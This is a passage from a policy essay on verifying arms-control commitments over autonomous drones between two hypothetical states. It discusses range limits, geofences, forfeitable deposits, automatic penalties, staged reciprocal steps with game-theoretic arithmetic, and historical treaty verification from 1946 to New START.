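A limit on range could avoid some of this conflict. Drones with a range of 100 kilometres, launched from 120 kilometres inside the border, could attack an invading army but couldn't reach State B. State A would have to leave the first 20 kilometres of its territory undefended by drones. The launchers would also have to be fixed structures, since trucks could carry mobile ones forward in under an hour.

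State A might prefer a geofence, which is software that disables a drone outside a permitted area. Patell and Guest point out that such a rule is simpler than a ban on striking first. The weapon only has to determine where it is, not whether someone has attacked. But State A might be able to remove the software as quickly as Russia could have re-aimed its missiles, and a small battery is harder to get around.

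Aarne and Petrie think states could fairly easily verify a promise not to build huge numbers of drones, even without special chips. But they see no good answer yet to the risk that a state converts its civilian drones to military use. A chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Hidden weapons also matter more when declared forces are small. Fifty undeclared drones would add 5% to a force of 1,000 but 25% to a force of 200.

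### Deposits and penalties

State A could deposit something valuable with a third party and agree to forfeit it if State A broke its promise. In the earlier game, State A gained 2 by betraying State B (5 instead of 3). A deposit worth more than 2 would outweigh that gain if State A were certain to lose it after attacking. To discourage State A from even keeping a hidden controller, the deposit would have to be larger, because inspectors might not find the controller. If they had a 40% chance of finding it, the deposit would have to be worth more than 2 / 0.4 = 5.

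State A must be able to keep the deposit if it behaves. Patell and Guest show that spending money to signal good intentions doesn't work well for a state that is about to become overwhelmingly powerful. An aggressive state would pay too, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready.

Deposits present three difficulties. First, if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until the day after to attack. One solution is to deposit something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in another country that it operates remotely. Second, the right size is hard to set, because a sum that deters an aggressive state may be more than any government would agree to risk. Third, a state strong enough to attack its rival may be strong enough to seize the deposit. The third party could destroy the deposit as soon as the attack began, which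 would force the attacker to strike two targets at once.

A penalty can also be automatic. Under the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest cite this as a precedent for automatic penalties. State A's friends can't easily block such a penalty, but a false or forged alarm would trigger it against an honest state.

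Penalties also can't deter a controller that State A doesn't know about. If a foreign intruder had hidden a program in State A's radio relay, State A would lose its deposit for someone else's cheating. That risk would at least give State A a strong reason to search its network beforehand.

### Small reciprocal steps

The states could divide the commitment into stages. State A might put 100 drones under the attested system, State B might pull some troops back from the border, and State A would then add another 100. If either state failed to take its next step, the other would stop.

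Suppose the states divide the earlier game into ten equal steps. In each step, cheating gains State A 0.2 and leaves State B 2.3 worse off than mutual restraint would, instead of 23 worse off all at once. If State A cheats in the first step, it gives up nine later steps of mutual restraint, each worth 0.2 more than mutual arming. That is a loss of 1.8, far more than the 0.2 it gains by cheating. In the last step, however, State A has no later steps to lose. If State B expects State A to cheat then, it will arm in the last step, which removes State A's reason for restraint in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

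The usual remedy is to avoid a known last step. The states could keep exchanging inspections and small concessions indefinitely, so that each always has something to lose. This works less well if one side expects to become strong enough to no longer need the other's cooperation, since it could comply fully until then. The arithmetic also holds only if harm divides evenly into tenths, but State A might do most of the damage with its first few hundred drones.

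States may also disagree about the order of the steps. *Verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the American plan of June 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, with controls that would take effect in stages. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first, but the Americans would have kept theirs until the controls were working. SIPRI notes that the two sides' first important argument was not about how much inspection they needed.

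When states limit arms in steps, later treaties can require less verification. Ifft reports that after their experience with the first START treaty, the United States and Russia decided they could inspect the destruction of weapons less often under New START. By then they trusted each other more, and many of the bases had closed. But the trust didn't last, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

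### Is partial proof worth having?

One view is that states should accept adequate verification rather than hold out for proof, because the alternative may be war. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) calls an agreement effectively verifiable if monitors can outdo potential cheats, the verification suits the other side's record and the harm a violation would do, and remedies could reverse the damage in time. SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that the only workable standard is essentially Paul Nitze's, which is to detect violations in time to respond.

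Aarne and Petrie support this view with a simple model of two blocs racing to develop AI. Suppose each bloc values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. Then even a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both could keep them in the agreement. This result may be too optimistic for State A's case, because a surprise drone attack might offer better odds than 75% and carry less risk of a shared catastrophe.

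The opposing view is that partial proof invites exploitation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a paper on American agreements with the Soviet Union, argues that imperfect verification did not deter Soviet violations and that many of them mattered militarily. One example is the SS-25, a new missile that the paper considers a breach of the SALT II treaty. State B could suffer similarly if a few clean inspections persuaded it to withdraw troops it would need against a hidden controller.

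Sceptics can also set a standard that no agreement could meet. Daley cites opponents of a nuclear test ban, who pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could adopt the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining chance of cheating as grounds to reject the ban. Daley suggests that states test such evasion methods together before their negotiating positions harden.

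State B can partly trust State A by making concessions it can reverse within the warning time. If State A would need 60 hours to convert a dangerous number of drones, and State B would notice within 24, State B would have at least 36 hours to respond. It could safely move its troops to bases from which they could return in 12 hours, but it shouldn't disband them. If State A can change the keys by radio, State B should keep its troops where it would keep them if State A's generals commanded the drones.
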